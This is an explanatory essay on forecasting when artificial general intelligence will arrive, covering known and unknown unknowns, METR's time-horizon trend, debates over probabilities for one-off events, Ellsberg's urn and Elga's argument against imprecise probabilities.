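# Known and Unknown Unknowns in Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

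## What an AGI forecast says and what it can leave out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, and the estimates differ by years or decades. The difficulty comes partly from quantities that everyone in the field knows to be uncertain, such as how fast AI systems are improving, and partly from obstacles and shortcuts that no forecaster has thought of. People who plan large engineering projects have long called these known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

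A forecast also needs a milestone, which is the defined event it predicts. The milestone may be AGI under some definition, or something narrower, such as AI that can take over all the programming at an AI company. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, called a timeline, instead of a single year.

### Reading a timeline

Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, divides 100% of probability as follows.

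| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 30% |
| 2032–2035 | 20% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2070 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2070 | 5% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

The forecaster gives even odds that the milestone comes by the end of 2035, the median date. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 (the 10% date) to the end of 2070 (the 90% date). The forecaster therefore gives a one in ten chance that the milestone comes within two years, and the same chance that it comes after 2070 or not at all.

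The distribution has a long right tail, so probability declines slowly towards the late dates. Dividing each period's probability by its length in years shows that the most likely years are 2029 to 2031, at nearly 7% each. Yet the forecaster gives only a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. Someone who planned for AGI to arrive in one of the most likely years would therefore be planning for a date by which the forecaster expects it not to have arrived.

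A forecast that gives any probability to "never", such as the 5% in this row, has no average date, so the median is the safer summary. If the forecaster moved seven percentage points from the dated rows to "never", raising it to 12%, the running total would stop at 88%. No date would then have 90% of the probability before it, so the 80% interval would have no upper end.

Real timelines have much the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches the best human experts on nearly every cognitive task. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval stretched from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord's complaint is that "four years" is a hopeless summary of such a curve, because most listeners will hear "three to five".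 (Ord also argues that lasting disagreement among experts should push everyone towards wide distributions.)

Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the newer forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing with Kokotajlo for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. The overall chance of arrival by a given date must also include the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 60% for arrival by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%.

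A condition like that is at least published, but the table doesn't show where its spread came from. One forecaster might get an 80% interval of 2028 to 2070 by varying a few quantities on a list. Another might get a narrower range from the same list and then widen it because they suspect the list is incomplete. Both could publish the same numbers.

### Known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

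Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made this vocabulary famous at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter mentioned reports that no evidence tied Iraq directly to terrorist organisations, and asked whether any evidence showed that Iraq was supplying them, or was willing to supply them, with weapons of mass destruction. According to the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, things people know they know; known unknowns, the gaps they are aware of; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He thought unknown unknowns had historically caused the most difficulty.

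At the briefing where Rumsfeld spoke of unknown unknowns, a reporter pointed out that he had been asked whether he knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable. The same objection applies to forecasters who cite unknown unknowns in answer to a question on which evidence is available. The existence of unknown unknowns also does not by itself favour the date a forecaster already had in mind.

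Engineers were using the distinction by the 1960s. In 1968 Hudson Drake, of the aerospace company North American Rockwell, took part in an industry study of why weapons programmes kept running late and over budget. According to the OSD Historical Office, the US Defense Secretary's official historians, Drake separated the technical problems a contractor knew about and expected to solve from "unanticipated unknowns". A contractor could estimate the cost of the known problems quite precisely, but nobody could estimate the cost of the others. Drake's example was the brakes of the C-5A transport aircraft. Brakes of standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, so the builders had to develop beryllium ones. In the same year Lieutenant General William Bunker was already using the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" for the technical problems of complex weapons, and the industry came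 to call the second kind "unk-unks".

Drake's account came from the contractors' side, and contractors had an obvious interest in blaming overruns on things nobody could have foreseen. A forecast can also miss badly without any unknown unknowns, and a case in the official history gives reason to be wary of that explanation. Cost estimates for the Mark II, an electronic navigation and attack system for the F-111 aircraft, rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. Testing did turn up some surprises, but a Pentagon analyst who reviewed the programme in May 1968 attributed the overrun mainly to unrealistic estimates by both the Air Force and the contractor, and to the contractor's having bid low in the expectation of recovering the money later.

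Surprises can still be frequent enough to plan for. A 1963 study by the research institute RAND, which the same history describes, reviewed the Air Force's six most recent fighters. Four had ended up with different engines than planned, and five with substantially modified airframes. A planner could not have told from this which part of the next fighter would change, but it would have been foolish to expect no change.

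Rumsfeld named three of the four possible combinations and left out the unknown known, which is something that people know, or could easily look up, but fail to use. (The philosopher Slavoj Žižek uses the phrase for beliefs that people hold but refuse to admit to.) This happens in forecasting too, but it is easier to fix than an unknown unknown, which may be something nobody has thought of or written down. Asking colleagues or reading the small print may be enough to find an unknown known.

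### The same classes in AI forecasting

The time horizon is one of the most closely watched numbers in AI forecasting. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the AI should succeed half the time. The tasks come from software work. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon in its original dataset doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

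The doubling time is a known unknown. Forecasters know that it matters and have data on it, but they disagree about its value. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

A small calculation shows what hangs on it. Suppose that today's AI has a horizon of 16 hours and that the milestone needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. (Both figures are invented.) The required horizon is 125 times longer, which is very nearly seven doublings. The wait is the number of doublings times the doubling time:

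- at 4 months per doubling, 28 months;
- at 5.5 months, 38.5 months;
- at 7 months, 49 months.

Errors in the starting point move the forecast less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the method. The horizons themselves were less certain, since one plausible kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fastest pace. The reanalysis covers only the trend so far. Whether future doublings will take as long as past ones is a separate and harder known unknown.

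The endpoint is also uncertain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or even whether any finite one would. This doubt is much deeper than doubt about the doubling time, but it is still a known unknown because they have written it down.

METR's chart also involves an unknown known. METR states that it measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A forecaster who treats the far end of the trend as solid measurement has overlooked this published fact.

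Now suppose the milestone also requires an ability that is on nobody's list and that training on software tasks does not improve. The forecaster varies the doubling time between four and seven months and publishes a range of 28 to 49 months. At month 28 the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, but the AI still cannot do the job, and developers need another three years to find out why and fix it. The milestone arrives at month 64, 15 months after the range ends. Estimating the doubling time more carefully would not have corrected the forecast, because the calculation did not include the missing ability.

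A surprise can just as easily speed up progress. Suppose an unforeseen training method appears at month 8 and cuts the doubling time from four months to two. Two of the seven doublings are complete by then and the other five take ten months, so the milestone arrives at month 18 instead of month 28. A forecaster who only ever adds time for the unexpected is therefore assuming that all surprises slow progress.

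Nobody can give a current example of an unknown unknown, since writing it down would name it, but people can observe factors being named over time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of abilities that bear on AI research and warned that such abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A gap between progress on automatically checkable tasks and progress on tasks that need judgement would have been an unknown unknown for a forecaster who extrapolated the coding trend without asking whether one carries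 over to the other. After reading these results, the forecaster would know about the gap but not how fast judgement is improving, so it would be a known unknown.

Whether a factor is a known or an unknown unknown therefore depends on who is forecasting, and many researchers had worried about judgement long before this forecaster did. Naming a factor also does not make the forecast more precise. The forecaster in this example now has one more uncertain quantity to consider, so should probably widen the interval, and has learned little about how many other factors are missing.

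Not every surprise is an unknown unknown, as the AI Futures Project's record shows. Its forecasters have predicted both too much progress and too little. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to imply that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

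The forecasters' model already included AI speeding up AI research, but they seem to have given too little probability to large speedups. The model's structure may also have been wrong, something may have been missing from it, or an event with a 4% chance may simply have happened. The forecasters considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Even after the event, an outsider may be unable to tell a badly judged known unknown from a true unknown unknown.

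### When the milestone itself is vague

Some disagreement about dates comes from the vague boundary of the term "AGI" rather than from missing knowledge of either kind. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers see it clearly from below, but as they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say at any step that they have just entered. Hours later they are plainly above it. The cloud was real and worth preparing for, but the word is least useful at the edge. Ord thinks AI is already in the haze. An article in *Nature* in February argued that current systems count as AGI, and Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

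A known unknown differs from vagueness because it has an answer that somebody could in principle find out. Two people might agree on everything AI systems can do in a given year and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. They would have to agree on a definition to resolve this, because no further experiment would help.

A wide interval can reflect an unclear definition of AGI as well as uncertainty about the future. Suppose a forecaster expects a modest version of AGI between 2027 and 2029 and a demanding version between 2034 and 2040, and, asked only about "AGI", answers "2027 to 2040". Much of that width comes from not having settled what the word means. Specifying the milestone would remove this ambiguity at once, which more data on AI progress would not do. For the same reason, the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 does not directly contradict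 Ord's median of 2038. Ord's date is for transformative AI, meaning AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Lifland and colleagues probably do disagree with Ord, but the two dates alone do not show by how much.

After choosing a milestone, a forecaster has to choose a form for the forecast. It might be one probability for each date, a range of probabilities, or a few scenarios without probabilities. Scenarios may appeal to those who agree with the economist Frank Knight that some uncertainty cannot be measured. In any of these forms, the forecaster also has to decide how much room to leave for things nobody has thought of, which could make AGI arrive earlier or later than expected.

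## Risk, uncertainty and the probability of a one-off event

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can count how often it has arrived in similar circumstances. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether such an event can have a probability and, if so, what that probability means.

### What Knight and Keynes thought people could measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. Someone with a perfect die can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike earlier ones for a count to be much use. The manufacturer has to rely on judgement, and Knight called the result an estimate.

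Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and "uncertainty" for the rest, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty. The date of AGI looks much more like Knightian uncertainty than risk.

Knight's position is milder than its reputation, though. Knight stressed that business people do judge how likely their estimates are to be right, and that their confidence matters as much to what they do as the estimate itself. The difference from insurance was one of degree. Nothing is wholly unique, so anyone who accepts loose similarities can form a class of cases. One possible class is a person's own past judgements on all sorts of subjects, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments now score. Knight even thought that in a single isolated case it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. (He added that sensible people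 rarely treat a case as isolated, unless their life or whole fortune is at stake.)

Knightian uncertainty also differs from an unknown unknown, because Knight's manufacturer knows what the question is. Knight mentioned separately, and only in passing, events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

In the same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes went further. *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) argued that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always rank them. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes saw no reason why rain must be more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as not. People may then decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

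Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a price for insuring almost anything, but their quotes do not show that anyone had a definite probability in mind, because an underwriter needs only a premium that exceeds the risk. Keynes illustrated this with their rates for the US presidential election of 1912. On 23 August a buyer could insure against a win by Woodrow Wilson for 60% of the sum insured, by William Taft for 30%, and by Theodore Roosevelt for 20%. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three would take in £110 for every £100 paid out.

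In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) listed some matters on which he thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability, including the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. But he also observed that the need to act makes practical people behave as if they had done the calculation.

### Reading a probability off a bet

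The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already offered a way to put numbers on such beliefs in a 1926 essay, written partly as a criticism of Keynes's *Treatise*. He proposed measuring a person's belief by the bets they would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended it from bets to choices in general, and proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if they assigned probabilities to events. On this view a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence, so a one-off event can have a probability just as a coin toss can.

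Suppose someone says they have no idea whether AGI, under an agreed definition, will arrive by the end of 2035. They are offered a choice of two bets. One pays £100 if AGI arrives by then, and the other pays £100 if they draw a red ball from a box of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. If they prefer the bet on AGI, their credence is above 10%. Other balls are then replaced with red ones until they switch to the bet on the box. If they switch at about 40 red balls, their credence is about 40%, even though they said they had no idea.

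Betting also limits which numbers can go together. Imagine a client in 1912 who thinks that each of the three Lloyd's rates is fair, and so buys one policy of each kind, each paying £100:

- the Wilson policy costs £60;
- the Taft policy costs £30;
- the Roosevelt policy costs £20.

The client pays £110 and gets back £100 if any of the three candidates wins, a loss of £10. If a fourth candidate won, the client would lose the whole £110. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. A forecaster who gave 60% to AGI by 2035, 30% to a later date and 20% to never would be open to the same loss. If the three numbers added up to only 90%, a bookmaker could buy the three bets from the forecaster for £90 and collect £100. The forecaster can avoid both kinds of loss only if the credences add up to 100%.

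The Dutch book argument gives no reason to prefer a credence of 40% to one of 98%, since credences of 98%, 1% and 1% also add up to 100%. It also assumes that people will buy and sell a bet at the same price. Someone who would pay at most £20 for the 2035 bet, and would sell it for no less than £60, is not open to this kind of loss and has not revealed a single credence. With the box of balls, they have to choose at every step, but their choices between 20 and 60 red balls may be as arbitrary as the decision about Keynes's umbrella.

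Bets on AGI have a further problem, because AGI might change what money is worth. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 50% but expects an extra pound to be worth half as much to them if AGI has arrived. If they settle the bet in 2035, they should pay at most about £33 for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI has arrived by then. At that price they gain £67 if AGI arrives, worth about £33 to them, and lose £33 if it does not. Anyone who inferred their credence from the price would put it at 33% instead of 50%. Savage's method avoids this by assuming that a prize is worth the same however the event turns out, which is reasonable for elections but doubtful for AGI.

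### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, described a set of choices in which many people break Savage's rules. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Before drawing one ball, a person chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
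|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Bet A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60, so both times they choose the bet with known odds.

No single probability for black fits both the choice of A over B and the choice of D over C. Someone who prefers A to B must think black less likely than red. If they guess, for example, that there are 20 black balls and 40 yellow, C wins on 70 balls and D on only 60, so they should choose C. To prefer D, they would need to think black more likely than red. C and D differ from A and B only in also paying out on yellow, which adds the same chance of winning to both bets and so should not change anyone's preference. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

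Ellsberg put the problem to colleagues and did not run a controlled experiment. He reported that several of them, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after seeing the conflict. That counts against the claim that betting always reveals a credence, and also against Knight's remark that measurability makes no difference in a single case. (Some theorists respond by replacing the single probability with a set of them.)

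The economist Howard Raiffa soon published a defence of the single number. A person can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mix of black and yellow, the chance of winning is half the black share plus half the yellow share, which is one third, the same as for red. So a person who can choose the colour has no good reason to pay extra for the red bet. This argument works because the bets on black and yellow mirror each other, but preparing for early AGI rarely mirrors preparing for late AGI.

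### The case against a number for AGI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make one of the most detailed cases against trusting numbers of this kind. They object to the use of extinction probabilities in public policy, but accept that companies may find risk forecasts helpful and think milestone forecasts are more achievable. Although their case is not about AGI dates, each of its main premises has a counterpart for them.

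Narayanan and Kapoor start by arguing that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. Car insurers have one, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of past accidents might change an estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these are little help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters of AGI dates have somewhat better reference classes, such as earlier technologies and earlier progress in AI, but choosing among them is a judgement that can move the forecast by decades.

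*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024), defends assigning probabilities to one-off events. On the problem of reference classes, Alexander argues that everyone starts with some knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should, in his view, say 50%. Most people find that absurd because they know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. This knowledge narrows the range of reasonable probabilities, even though it doesn't provide a frequency.

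The claim that ignorance implies a probability of 50% is weaker than the rest of the argument. A person who knows nothing about AGI could divide the future into "by 2035" and "after 2035 or never" and give each half. But they could also divide it into "by 2030", "2031 to 2035" and "after 2035 or never" and give each a third, which would put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 67%. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one division to the other. This objection does not affect the argument that people know more than they admit.

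Good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Some AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids, which seems right. Forecasts based on METR's time horizon have the same weakness, since forecasters have a trend but no tested theory of how long it will last or what horizon would amount to AGI.

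If the lack of a tested theory ruled out numerical probabilities, it would also rule out phrases like "very unlikely". Alexander imagines experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050, find many obstacles, and conclude that it is very unlikely. They have no formal model, yet nobody would call their conclusion meaningless. If they can say "very unlikely", they can also say "about 5%", which is clearer to a space agency that would plan differently for 5% and 25%.

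Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people give numbers more authority than they deserve because they assume a method lies behind them. They also doubt that everyone interprets the same probability in the same way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But Khan's number also revealed this disagreement, which nobody would have noticed if she had said only that she was an optimist.

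That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticise most harshly, calling subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records or training in forecasting) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart.

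A good record on other questions would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. That overstates the difficulty for tournaments, where people answer the same questions and much of the luck cancels out. Under the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough with either rule. This is still hopeless in practice, but the problem concerns very small probabilities. A few hundred ordinary questions can test a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 if skill on those questions carries over to AGI, but the main dispute is whether it does.

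Alexander thinks the demand for authority misunderstands what a probability is for. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily sorted into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although we know much more about some of them than others. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Alexander agrees that forecasters hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about Mars.

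It is useful to ask AGI forecasters how they reached their probabilities, because they can agree on the evidence and still give different numbers. Two forecasters might both see very few ways for AGI to arrive by 2030, but one says 3% and the other says 20% because the second leaves more room for being wrong about what is possible. If they exchange only the numbers, they may argue about AI when they actually disagree about how far to trust their own reasoning.

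Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept Alexander's defence in principle. They still object, partly on political grounds, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that "this forecaster is usually right" is not one. This is a strong argument against banning something because of a 10% forecast alone, but it does not apply to a company or a family deciding how to prepare.

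Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how forecasts of AGI dates define the milestone. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, which they thought were a poor guide to AI's effects on the world.

### Can an undiscovered idea have a probability?

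People who call AGI too uncertain for numbers need a reason that applies to AGI. A pinball's path becomes unpredictable after enough bounces because tiny errors in measuring the ball's position grow with each one. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason that would apply to technology in general. He argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know now what people will only discover later. If AGI needs an idea that no one has had, a forecaster seems unable to say how far away it is.

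Even the person best placed to judge how near a solution is may have no idea. In September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was trying to repair a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that had been open for more than 350 years. On the morning of the 19th, he was close to giving up when he took a last look at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to fix it.

Wiles's story shows that a researcher can be close to a discovery without knowing it. A low probability could still have been reasonable that morning, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Also, the story is famous because Wiles succeeded, and people are less likely to tell stories about mathematicians who felt just as stuck and were right.

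Popper's argument also confuses the content of an idea with the event of someone having it. If people could choose between receiving £100 if anyone demonstrates a practical room-temperature superconductor by next Friday and receiving £100 if nobody does, almost everyone would choose the second, although they can't describe the missing discovery. They therefore think the demonstration is less likely than not, and a few comparisons with draws from a box of balls would lower the upper limit on their probability to far below 50%.

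For AGI the comparisons run out sooner. Suppose a forecaster counts four major advances in AI over the past 20 years, expects them to continue at that average rate, and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one more in the next five years is then 63%. (These numbers are invented.) The forecaster also has to guess how likely each advance is to be the one that AGI needs:

- at one in twenty, the chance of getting it within five years is 5%;
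- at one in five, 18%;
- at one in two, 39%.

The count of advances can at least be checked, but the guess about each one has hardly any support, and changing it can change the answer by a factor of eight. A forecaster who presented 18% as a finding would deserve Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. But the exercise does rule out an answer of 95%, which would contradict the forecaster's own beliefs. The whole exercise may be irrelevant, though, because AGI may not need a new idea.

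### Acting on a weak number

A probability estimate can be too poorly supported to defend in an argument and still be good enough for a decision. Suppose preparing for AGI would save a company £100 million if AGI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise. If the company cares only about the average result, it should prepare whenever the probability of arrival is higher than the cost of preparing divided by £100 million. At a cost of £2 million, that threshold is 2%, so the company should prepare on any estimate from 5% to 39%. At £50 million, the threshold is 50%, so it should not prepare on any of them, and in neither case does it need to know which estimate is right.

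The company still has to choose whether to prepare, even if it refuses to give a probability. If it spends nothing because the date is unknowable, it acts as a company confident that AGI will come late would. Masrani (2020), in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that people should choose the idea that best survives criticism, without calculating probabilities. Criticism might well reveal a cheaper plan, or show that preparing would not save money. But if the only options left are to prepare or not, the critics will soon be arguing about how likely AGI is within five years.

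Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under the essay that the policies should also help if the risk is high. That seems fair, and for AGI dates it means checking that a plan would help whether AGI arrives early or late. Only some plans will pass both checks. If preparation costs a company £10 million, the company should go ahead at a probability of 39% but not at 5%. Using 18% to decide would mean staking the money on a guess that one advance in five is the one AGI needs.

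## Ranges of probability and degrees of confidence

A forecaster whose estimates of the probability of AGI run from 5% to 39% could publish the whole range, or a single figure with a note on how much evidence supports it. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out the theory of ranges in some detail. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies mostly attach notes about the evidence.

### What a range means

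An imprecise probability is a set of probability functions used in place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which each member holds one complete and consistent set of credences. The lowest figure any member gives to an event is the event's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability.

Suppose the members' probabilities for AGI range from 10% to 50% by the end of 2030 and from 30% to 70% by the end of 2035. (These figures are invented.) The ranges overlap, but every member thinks arrival by 2035 is at least as likely as arrival by 2030. The theory keeps the whole set of forecasts because the ends of each range alone don't capture facts like this.

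The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did most to establish the use of probability ranges, allowed a person's buying price for a bet to differ from their selling price. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and the members of a committee value it at between £10 and £50. At £8 every member would buy the ticket, and at £60 every member would sell it. At £30 they disagree, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy or sell.

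A forecaster who bets this way is safe from a Dutch book. They would pay less than £50 for the opposite ticket, which pays £100 if AGI has not arrived by then, and ask for more than £90 to sell it. Buying both tickets would therefore cost them less than £60 and return £100, while selling both would bring in more than £140 and require them to pay out £100.

Having no answer at £30 is different from being indifferent. Someone with a credence of exactly 30% is indifferent at £30, so a discount of one penny would persuade them to buy, whereas the committee would still disagree at £25. Supporters of ranges think this indecision is often the right response to thin evidence. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends it for the distant consequences of people's actions, where it may be indeterminate which of two outcomes is more likely. Ranges also explain the popular choices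 in Ellsberg's urn, since someone who judges each bet by the lowest probability in its range will prefer the known odds both times.

Exact credences can produce a range too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that there will be enough computing power for AGI by 2035 and a 70% chance that researchers will have found the right methods by then, but has no idea how the two are connected. The chance of both is at most 60%, and at least 30% because the two credences add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 points. A forecaster who multiplies them to get 42% has assumed that computing power and methods are independent.

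### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would never assign a range of probabilities to a claim. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he imagines someone who offers two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. In an AGI version of his example, the claim is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, and the range is 30% to 70%.

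| Bet | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Average result at 30% | Average result at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | lose $10 | win $15 | +$7.50 | −$2.50 |
| Second | win $15 | lose $10 | −$2.50 | +$7.50 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and does not change their mind about AGI in between. The committee disagrees about each bet, so refusing each one seems reasonable. But refusing both means turning down the $5 that accepting both would guarantee. Nobody with a single credence would do that, because refusing the first bet makes sense only at a credence of 60% or more, and refusing the second only at 40% or less.

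Defenders of ranges therefore need a rule for choosing that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga considers the candidates. A person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, but then 30% to 70% would amount to 50% in every decision, and they would have little reason to object to saying "50%". Another possible rule is that refusing the first bet narrows the person's range to between 60% and 70%, which would make them want the second. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make people more confident that it will rain.

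A person might also refuse the first bet while planning to accept the second. Elga's objection is that once the first bet is gone, the second has exactly the same consequences as it would have had on its own. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently because of an earlier plan. (Some philosophers disagree and think that rational people stick to their plans.)

Two years later Elga conceded that one rule escapes the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), the rule is to look at the lowest average result that any committee member expects from each option, and to choose the option for which this figure is highest. With the bets in the table, a person who follows the rule can work backwards:

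- If they have accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves them with a worst figure of −$2.50. They would accept.
- If they have refused the first bet, accepting the second has a worst figure of −$2.50, while refusing it gives them $0. They would refuse.

At the first offer, then, they are really choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and they accept both bets.

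Elga points out that this cautious rule has an odd side effect: it sometimes makes a person pay to avoid relevant information. Other philosophers reject Elga's starting point, that refusing both bets is irrational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, complains that Elga gives no argument for it and only invites readers to agree. But Chandler also finds that the most permissive rules break even a milder version of Elga's requirement. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probability can make reasonable sequences of choices. They are willing to defend rules that merely permit a person to refuse both bets.

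That defence is hard to accept when the person sees both offers coming, since taking both leaves them better off whatever happens. But the lesson seems to be about how to choose, and a forecaster can report a range and still consider the offers together before deciding. A company's board could make the same mistake if it considered two projects separately, one that pays off only if AGI comes early and one that pays off only if it comes late. It might reject both, even if together they would make money either way.

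### Ranges that never narrow

A range can be so wide that no evidence will change it, a problem known as belief inertia. A narrower range can respond to evidence. Suppose the members' figures for AGI by 2030 run from 10% to 50%, and a new result appears that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. Each member multiplies their odds by four, so 10% becomes 31% and 50% becomes 80%. The range moves up, though it also widens slightly. If the result had instead been a hundred times as likely, the original range would have moved to between 92% and 99%.

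Now suppose the committee has a member for every probability between 0% and 100%. After the first result, the member at 1% moves to 4%, and another member moves from 0.25% to 1%. However strong the evidence is, another member always moves to the probability that someone has left, so the range still runs from 0% to 100%.

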